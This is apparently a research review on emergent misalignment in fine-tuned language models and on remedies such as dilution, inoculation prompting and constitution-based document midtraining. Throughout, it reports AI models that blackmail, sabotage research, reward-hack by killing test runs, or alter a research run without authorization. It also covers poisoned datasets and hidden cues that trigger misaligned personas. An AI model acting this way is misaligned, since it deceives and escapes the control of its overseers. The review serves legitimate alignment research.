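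According to the persona account, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects among them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest asking what sort of character would give response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training on that example should make the assistant more like that character. A programmer who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code should make the assistant more malicious in general.

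The idea resembles Bayesian updating. Let $M$ be a malicious character, $H$ a helpful one, and $D$ a dataset of $n$ examples. The odds that the assistant is malicious are then

$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(H\mid D)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,M)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,H)}.$$

$M$ is more likely than $H$ to write an unrequested security flaw, so each such example raises the odds of $M$. Both characters would write flawed code if a teacher asked for it, so the ratio of their probabilities is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Training never calculates these odds, so this is only an analogy, but it fits the result of the teaching control.

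Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. They found the features that became more active after training on bad answers, then tested them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model writes. The most influential feature activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

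Reasoning models provide a second kind of evidence. After OpenAI's o3-mini was rewarded for bad answers in reinforcement learning, its reasoning sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy".

A single evil character is too simple an explanation, though, because several of the other influential features involve sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more false statements, while steering with a satire feature did increase false statements.

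*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering with one feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did. The persona account can explain this, because a chat response is evidence about the assistant's own character in a way that a story about a villain is not. But the questions and answers were also written by a model, unlike the documents,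 and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of who wrote the text.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and most of this evidence comes from deliberately bad datasets rather than ordinary SFT data. Another explanation is that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to the parameters than learning only the narrow misbehaviour. Both explanations could be true, since a ready-made character might make the broad change small.

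### Does good data dilute the harm?

Bad examples in a real mixture would be surrounded by good ones. Wang and colleagues fixed the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 75% of the data was insecure code, or once 25% was subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the test questions did not yet detect misalignment. The share of bad examples is a crude measure because, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and the worst ones differ from model to model.

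Dubiński and colleagues tested whether dilution removes misalignment or hides it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat requests that GPT-4.1 had answered. They then asked the standard questions both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers.

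| Test | Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | Up to 90% | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| With the coding prompt | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the coding prompt | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code in the fine-tuning data from 90% to 20% barely lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. The misaligned answers were as broad as in the original experiment, with harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code. The team calls this conditional misalignment.

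Their explanation is that a model can reduce its loss on bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by learning to behave badly in contexts that resemble those examples. Adding good chats penalizes the first but not the second.

This may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions at 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. Wang and colleagues' good examples were secure code for similar requests, so the prompts did little to distinguish good examples from bad. Dubiński and colleagues used chats, which resemble the test questions. The two teams also graded answers differently, which could account for part of the gap.

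A larger share of insecure code did not always make GPT-4o more misaligned. When asked what it would do with one wish, the model's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell at some points as that share rose. The team trained six models at each of three shares to rule out chance. An average over eight questions can hide such reversals.

In a second experiment, the good and bad examples had the same form. The dataset had 6,000 recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves with baked cod, and the rest were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA matched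 that of the original model, so an ordinary truthfulness test would not have revealed the problem either. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave misaligned answers to several of the standard questions after training with only 10% poisonous recipes.

Training on good data afterwards can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained such a model on 10,000 ordinary chats. It then gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of standard questions and 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt. That is still above the original model's rate of zero, but far below the 20–25% that remained when GPT-4o was trained on good and bad data together.

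Training on the control data with a legitimate purpose can also cause some misalignment, although it had seemed not to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that data and phrased the test questions like the training requests, as material for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Misalignment can become conditional on the prompt even when the fine-tuning data contains no good examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three chat models only on bad medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to put the answer between two tags. The models then gave misaligned answers 12–23% of the time with that instruction and at most 1% of the time without it. Adding benign medical data changed these figures very little, and Saxena concludes that mixing good and bad data plays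 no role. But the models had already learned to behave well as assistants, so their earlier training may have provided the contrast between good and bad behavior. Models trained on bad financial advice also gave misaligned answers more often without the instruction, 6–16% of the time.

### Interleaving benign examples

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models could add benign examples to every customer's data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried this with bad data on code, law, medicine and security. They chose benign examples from WildGuardMix, either at random or by picking those most likely to counteract misalignment.

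To pick them, the team scored each example by how much less probable its response was under misaligned models than under an aligned one:

$$s=\frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's average loss per response token, and $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}$ is the same quantity averaged over several misaligned models. These models had learned from the other subjects, so the method did not require the customer's data in advance. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps responses with a very low loss from dominating the ranking. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which the team removed because they made the trained model's answers less coherent.

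The table gives percentages of answers to the standard questions for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the four subjects.

| Benign data added | Random: misaligned | Random: incoherent | Selected: misaligned | Selected: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 13.4 |

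Adding 5% benign data was enough to remove most of the misalignment, but larger random samples made the model's answers less coherent. Selecting the examples avoided this loss of coherence. Selection made less difference on Qwen2.5 32B, where the misalignment rate with 5% added was 4.5% for selected examples and 5.2% for random ones. Having the model answer the benign prompts itself improved coherence more, cutting incoherent answers from 7.4% to 1.8%. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that a model's own answers do less damage than another model's. Each figure comes from a single training run per subject.

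The benign data kept the bad behaviour from spreading but did not remove it. On new questions about the subject of the bad data, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers about 35% of the time, whether it was trained with no benign data or with 50% added at random. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage because they wanted to let customers teach a model narrow behaviours. But interleaving is a form of mixing, and they did not test the models with cues from the bad data, so they could have missed conditional misalignment.

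### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the responses. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

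With an inoculation prompt $p$, training lowers $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid p,x)$ instead of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Suppose $p$ tells the model to speak Spanish, which raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9. The word's contribution to the loss falls from 4.6 to about 0.1, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

Two findings support this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that brought out a behaviour more strongly before training also inoculated against it better. Tan and colleagues taught a small model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

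Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, odd tastes and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, a similar prompt worked much better on a large model than on a small one. After training on bad legal advice, it cut the rate of misaligned answers from 41% to 4.5% on Qwen2.5 32B, but only from 25% to 16% on the 7-billion-parameter version.

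Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported that the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in reinforcement learning. They think it breaks a learned association between cheating and malice. Synthetic documents can also target this association.

Like dilution, inoculation can leave misalignment that depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then led these models, but not the original model or models trained on secure code, to give misaligned answers. The comparison matters because some prompts bring out a trait even without fine-tuning, as *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) points out.

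In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer, and about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 prompts shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a user repeated that instruction and asked for the model's name, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The team also trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that answer at most 1% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was present, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could trigger the answer. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

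*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version that uses an invented token in the inoculation prompt. This version has the same weakness, and negating the prompt often still elicited misaligned behaviour.

Training a model on its own responses reduces the problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on false answers to trivia questions. When tested with the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

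Including the teacher's reasoning in the training data may also help. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before each false answer. The rate still fell to 6.3% when the team deleted that reasoning before training, so most of the improvement must come from something else.

Another remedy is to leave some examples uninoculated. If every training prompt contains the inoculation prompt, the training data has no examples of good behaviour without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt for most examples but gave a small clean subset a variety of other prompts. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training. This produced fewer misaligned answers than ordinary inoculation on all three datasets of harmful advice. The unwanted behaviour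 also appeared less often under unrelated prompts, though more often than after training on clean data alone.

The method depends on choosing the clean examples carefully. Putting bad examples in the clean group substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, whereas inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. A developer should therefore leave any doubtful example out of the clean group. The model can still show the bad behaviour when a prompt explicitly requests it.

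### Is partial suppression worth having?

Dubiński and colleagues still think these remedies can help. Mixing, later training on benign data, and inoculation often eliminate misalignment in ordinary conversation, and they generally make it rarer even when a cue is present. A model that misbehaves only in a few contexts should do less harm than one that misbehaves everywhere, as long as its developers don't treat passing standard tests as proof of safety.

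The benefit depends on how often the cue occurs in use. Few people ask a general chatbot to format its opinions as a Python string, but a coding assistant regularly processes such templates. Developers can write tests that resemble the bad examples if they know where those examples came from. Otherwise, they are unlikely to guess the right cue, especially if an instruction with the opposite meaning can also trigger the harmful behavior.

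### From small datasets to production mixtures

These experiments use thousands of examples, and the bad ones usually share one theme. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. Differences in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed the subject of the training data. Adding pretraining text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces. The paper attributes the traces to overfitting on a shared theme and warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for broadly trained ones. A few bad answers scattered across a million varied examples could have a much weaker effect.

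But production data has its own risks. According to Vetter and colleagues, language models wrote every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Developers can't take much reassurance from this, since models also wrote many of the responses in mixtures such as Tülu 3. Dubiński and colleagues note that production data comes from many teams and suppliers, each with its own format. Like the poisonous recipes, which all involved fish, errors from one supplier could therefore share a cue.

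The experiments also don't establish a safe share of bad data. The Hitler answers made up about 3% of the dataset. In a mixture the size of Tülu 3, that would be roughly 28,000 examples, far more than a developer is likely to overlook. The results show that standard tests can miss misalignment, but not how often this happens in production.

The closest evidence from a realistic pipeline comes from reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat and gave them further safety training on chat-like prompts. The models then looked aligned in chat, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

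## Do explanations and stories align a model better than examples?

Since a few thousand bad answers can change a model's behaviour on almost any subject, a small amount of good data might also have broad effects. Developers need such effects because they can't write an example for every situation. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and character it wants the model to have. The previous version listed separate principles. The new one also explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic believes a model must understand why it should behave in a certain way to judge unfamiliar situations well. Claude uses the constitution to write training data for later Claude models.

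*Teaching Claude Why* describes experiments on whether reasons work better than examples. They began with an invented scenario in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic considered three explanations: its training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, its training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or its safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Anthropic now thinks the gap was largely responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a story about a different, less trustworthy AI.

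### Examples of resisting temptation

Anthropic first tried training on situations like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The model responded to them, and a judge model discarded every response in which the assistant chose the unethical option. Training on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts reduced the average rate of misconduct in three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

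The assistant in these transcripts always did the right thing, but often without discussing the temptation. To get fuller responses, Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote, then removed them before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but now it also reasoned about its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

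| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Resisting temptations like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The results were similar when the team cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so dataset size doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the instruction also favoured particular values, such as openness and deference to humans. The model may have learned those values rather than a habit of thinking about ethics.

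Another instruction told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Misconduct fell further when Anthropic kept this instruction in the training prompts and paired it with well-behaved responses. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the instruction makes the good responses less probable, which should increase the effect of training on them.

### Advice to people in a dilemma

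Training on scenarios this close to the test lowers the misconduct rate, but a developer can no longer tell whether the model has improved in general. Anthropic therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It suggests automatic action only for small, reversible measures, and asks whether the company could speed up its approval process instead.

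The Anthropic team produced this "difficult advice" data in six steps:

1. Split the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Invent a moderately serious problem for each prompt, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it, for example by removing background that a real user would leave out.
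5. Generate a first response, using a system prompt that encourages agreement with the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to match that section as closely as possible.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also generalized better, as the model trained on advice misbehaved less on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on either set of temptations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

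Almost all of the benefit depended on the sixth step, in which the responses were rewritten. When the team skipped the fourth step, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. When it skipped the sixth, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no advice data. The unrevised responses already gave advice about ethical dilemmas and were written under a prompt that encouraged the constitution's values. Training on such advice was therefore not enough, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the decisions or the tone, and the ablation can't separate their effects.

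Google DeepMind has had similar results. Its *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on advice that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised in much the same way. The data helped on all four alignment tests, including one in which the model plays a therapist whose client has delusions. The critique and rewriting again seemed to matter most, and the team advises developers with small budgets to save their best model for that stage.

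Google DeepMind's training examples also had a side effect. To teach the model when to act on its own judgement, the team wrote examples in which the model asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification everywhere, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team built a tool to find such patterns in the data and mixed in the model's ordinary SFT data, because fine-tuning a finished model on advice alone was more likely to cause strange behaviour.

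### Documents and stories

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated text that resembles pretraining material, such as blog posts, academic papers and fiction, instead of on chats. Anthropic applied SDF to a base model and then fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant. To vary the documents, Claude listed about a hundred types, divided each into subtypes and drafted several documents per subtype. It then rewrote each draft and scored it for consistency with the constitution. Some documents criticize the constitution, as real web pages would.

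The stories portray AIs that act in accordance with the constitution. An early set of 14 million tokens significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories didn't target blackmail or the other tests. A later set of about 12,000 stories describes the AI's inner life as it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a hard conversation. Adding these to the other documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large collection that emphasized positive stories.

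That result isn't directly comparable with the advice results. The 65% is for blackmail alone, in a model trained only on the ordinary conversations after pretraining, whereas the 22% is an average over three tests for Claude Sonnet 4, which already had safety training. Anthropic's full collection of documents is also about a hundred times as large as the advice data, at over 300 million tokens. These experiments give no evidence that documents can achieve the same effect with less data.

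Anthropic explains the effect of the stories with the persona account, in which the stories improve the average behavior of the AI characters that a base model can imitate. A story can also narrate a character's reasons more naturally than a chat can. But the company doesn't know which features of the stories are necessary, and thinks any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work.

Documents about AIs may improve a model's behaviour even when the AIs in them behave badly. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, a second copy on the same number about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third on no such documents. All three then had the same training in mathematics, code and reasoning. On a blackmail test, the first copy behaved better than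 the second, but both behaved substantially better than the third. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures may make them more salient to a model, whether the AIs in the documents behave well or badly. Anthropic's stories were not tested against a similar control, so part of their benefit could come from their subject rather than the good behaviour they show.

### Why use documents instead of chats?

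Anthropic also turned each document into a chat, in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the answer conveys the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer details about it. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

A base model learns most of its facts from documents, so it may absorb new ones more easily from documents too. According to Anthropic, a chat that states unfamiliar facts might teach the model that the assistant invents answers about itself. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers encourages fabrication. Documents are therefore most clearly better for teaching a model what the constitution contains, while chats are a more natural way to teach it how to behave.

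*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a larger advantage for documents in teaching a value, compassion for animals. Training on documents about this value led to a score of 77% on a test of it, compared with 40% for instruction tuning. The study compared two complete training pipelines, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

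A model might learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often, which the company takes as evidence that the models partly internalized the content. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, so more training could have improved recall and behavior separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Claude Opus 4.5 does this.

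Other groups have seen more directly that a model can know something without acting on it. Google DeepMind's first midtrained models could name the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the same problem in models that could recall an implanted fact when asked but ignored it during a task where it was relevant. Writing documents about situations closer to the task helped, so at least some of these failures happened because the model did not recall the fact during the task.

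### Do the gains last through reinforcement learning?

Claude goes through reinforcement learning after SFT, so gains that disappeared during that stage would be of little use. Anthropic prepared four versions of a small, Haiku-class model to test whether the gains last.

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Chat fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Ordinary chats and agent tasks |
| 2 | Yes | The same as version 1 |
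| 3 | Yes | High-quality chats about avoiding harm |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's own values |

All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour. Anthropic reports that the versions that were more aligned at the start stayed ahead throughout, both in how rarely they misbehaved and in how often they did something admirable. Version 1 improved too, which is some evidence that this training had not caused the original blackmail problem.

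The later training pushed the models in the same direction as the documents, so this was a fairly easy test of whether the documents' effect lasts. It doesn't show what would happen in a long run of coding tasks where a model can earn rewards by cheating, and Anthropic says its methods probably would not stop a model from learning to cheat there. The experiment also had no version with high-quality chats and no documents, so it can't show how much of the lead such chats would produce on their own.

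Varying the context around requests helped during reinforcement learning as well. The team added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to ordinary harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the request, but misconduct in the agent tests fell somewhat faster with these additions.

Anthropic also notes that it ran the experiments mainly on models of Sonnet and Haiku size, using its own constitution and training systems, and that it does not fully understand why documents work. Its tests also cover only some kinds of misconduct. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completely avoided blackmail in the original test, but in one of Lynch and colleagues' newer scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered a research run without authorization in 13 of 20 trials, though it told the team each time.

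### Model Spec Midtraining and its replication

*Model Spec Midtraining* tests whether training on documents can change what a model learns from the same later examples. In its toy experiment, one model trains on documents that link a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and another trains on documents that link it to pro-American values. Both then train on the same chats in favour of cream cheese. If the models learn the reason for the preference from the documents, the first should come to give more weight to affordability and the second to pro-American values.

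Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this on six models. They point out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. Let $T(d,c)$ be the strength of the value, where $d$ is 1 if the model had the documents and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the same for the cream-cheese chats. The important quantity is the interaction

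$$I=\big[T(1,1)-T(0,1)\big]-\big[T(1,0)-T(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents when the chats follow, and the second is their effect without the chats. If $I$ is positive, the documents have a larger effect when the chats follow.

| Model | Interaction for affordability | Interaction for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | **+0.16** |
| Gemma | **+0.12** | +0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | **+0.09** |
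| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+0.20** | +0.01 |
| Granite | **+0.08** | **+0.06** |

The six results in bold are clearly above zero, and Gemma's result for America is marginal. Only Granite has a clear effect for both values. Mistral Nemo has the largest effect for affordability and almost none for America, while Llama shows the reverse.

*Model Spec Midtraining* also includes a more realistic experiment that uses documents about aligned conduct and 9,963 chats that include reasoning. The table gives the rates of misconduct the paper reports in agent scenarios, followed by what Baines and colleagues measured on the released models.

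| Training | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 54%, 51% | 68%, 67% |
| Chats only | 14%, 14% | 48%, 48% |
| Documents, then chats | 7%, 11% | 5%, 3% |

Adding the documents greatly reduced misconduct in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the chats had already removed most of it, and adding the documents reduced it by only a few more points.

Baines and colleagues then replaced some of the chats with ones that went against the intended values. When they replaced 2% of the chats, Qwen2.5's misconduct rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When they replaced 20%, the model trained on the documents returned to its original 67%. The original paper had suggested greater resistance, but its curve for this model had little room to rise because it started at about 50% misconduct, even though the paper elsewhere reports 5% for the same training.

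### Rules that no example demonstrates

Pretraining could have influenced all of these results, because every base model was trained on text about honesty and America. Baines and colleagues therefore invented a world in which a clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk may be motivated by profit and pick the cheapest crews, or by an egalitarian Charter that ignores price and favours qualified crews that have had little recent work.

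They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one motive or the other. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So documents can determine which motive a model acts on when the examples fit both.

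But only 164 contrary examples, 2% of the set, brought the Charter model down from 90% to 13%. The same change in the other direction brought the profit model down from 92% to 46%. The Bayesian analogy for personas helps explain this. An assignment that fits both motives equally well doesn't change the odds that the documents set between them. If each contrary example halved the odds of the documents' motive, 164 of them would multiply those odds by $2^{-164}$, which no realistic number of documents could offset. Real models are less sensitive than this, since the profit model fell only to 46%.

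After the contrary examples, the Charter model usually chose profit, but in conversation it still discussed and endorsed the Charter about as often as before. A developer who only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested fine-tuning examples that cover only part of the Charter. The examples demonstrated five of its seven clauses, and the models learned those with or without the Charter documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Many of the documents contained worked cases of those two clauses. When the team replaced those cases with general descriptions of the same total length, the benefit shrank in both models. Much of the documents' benefit may therefore come from the examples they contain.

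In a second invented setting, the dialect "Python 4", fine-tuning on some rules even made the model use others less often. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used the rules it knew only from documents 75% of the time. After fine-tuning on about a thousand examples that never used those rules, it used them 50% of the time.

These results may understate what a constitution can do. A clerk's clauses have no natural connection, so training a model on five of them is unlikely to make it follow the other two. Human virtues, however, tend to occur together in pretraining text, so examples of honesty might also make a model fairer. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

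### Constitutional principles in midtraining

The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (September 2026) describes a study by Desiree Cho and colleagues at Oxford and Geodesic Research. They added material based on Anthropic's constitution during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and SFT. They tested the model after midtraining, after SFT, and after further training on unrelated tasks.

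Their model did better than a control on several alignment tests, including unfamiliar questions, and was less likely to use blackmail. It lost little general ability. The advantage was less durable when a scenario involved pressure or conflicting values. Including constitutional content also seemed to matter more than how it was structured. These results are a useful outside check on Anthropic's, though the last one is slightly at odds with Anthropic's finding that some kinds of document work much better than others.

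### When documents change only what a model says

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use documents in place of an inoculation prompt. An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training it protects against, and a developer may not control all of a model's later training. A belief implanted in advance by the documents might protect the model even when the prompt is absent.

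Their 56,000 documents, about 200 million tokens, described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary web text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass these tests by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran.

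Before this training, the documents appeared to have worked. The model described reward hacking favourably when asked directly, in debates and under hostile prompts, and it approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a combined score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. The gap remained when Jose and Stastny left out a blackmail scenario in which the documents had already caused some misconduct before reinforcement learning. With inoculation prompts, models that cheated were about as aligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

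A second set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. The base model did not already make this connection. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents judged actions by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone, so the result clearly shows the interaction that Baines and colleagues looked for.

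Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can create a new association more easily than it can break one learned in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and malice. They suspect that their first set of documents strengthened that link. They used a single model and a single training environment, and updated only a small number of added parameters, so a larger effort might succeed in breaking the link.

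### What would reconcile the results?

The difference between new and existing associations explains part of the pattern. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* further supports this with documents that tied permission to misbehave to an invented token with no earlier meaning. A 120-billion-parameter model trained on these documents, and then on risky advice with the token in the prompt, gave misaligned answers in 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model trained with the same prompt but without the documents. The method did not work reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters.

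Yet if science fiction has taught models to associate AIs with misbehavior, Anthropic's stories also had to overcome existing associations. They succeeded with not much more text than Jose and Stastny used. The tasks may differ because pretraining text already contains many trustworthy characters, so a story about a good AI only has to make one of them more likely. Training a model to treat cheating as innocent, however, goes against nearly everything in that text about cheating.

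The later training also differed, consistently rewarding good behaviour in Anthropic's experiments. The documents did poorly when later training rewarded cheating or when even a few examples favoured a different motive. If this difference explains the results, documents mostly affect how a model interprets examples that agree with them, and a developer who relies on documents still has to check the rest of the data for contradictions.

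The starting model may also matter. Anthropic trained its base models on documents before teaching them to act as assistants, while Jose and Stastny started with a finished chat model. After weeks of unsuccessful midtraining, Google DeepMind made changes that helped, and it suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint was one of them. No one has tested this by repeating the reward-hacking experiment from a base model.

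Finally, document training may improve results on blackmail tests more easily than on other tests. Anthropic, Cho and colleagues, and OpenAI all found less blackmail after document training, but OpenAI found no consistent benefit in its other tests of agents.

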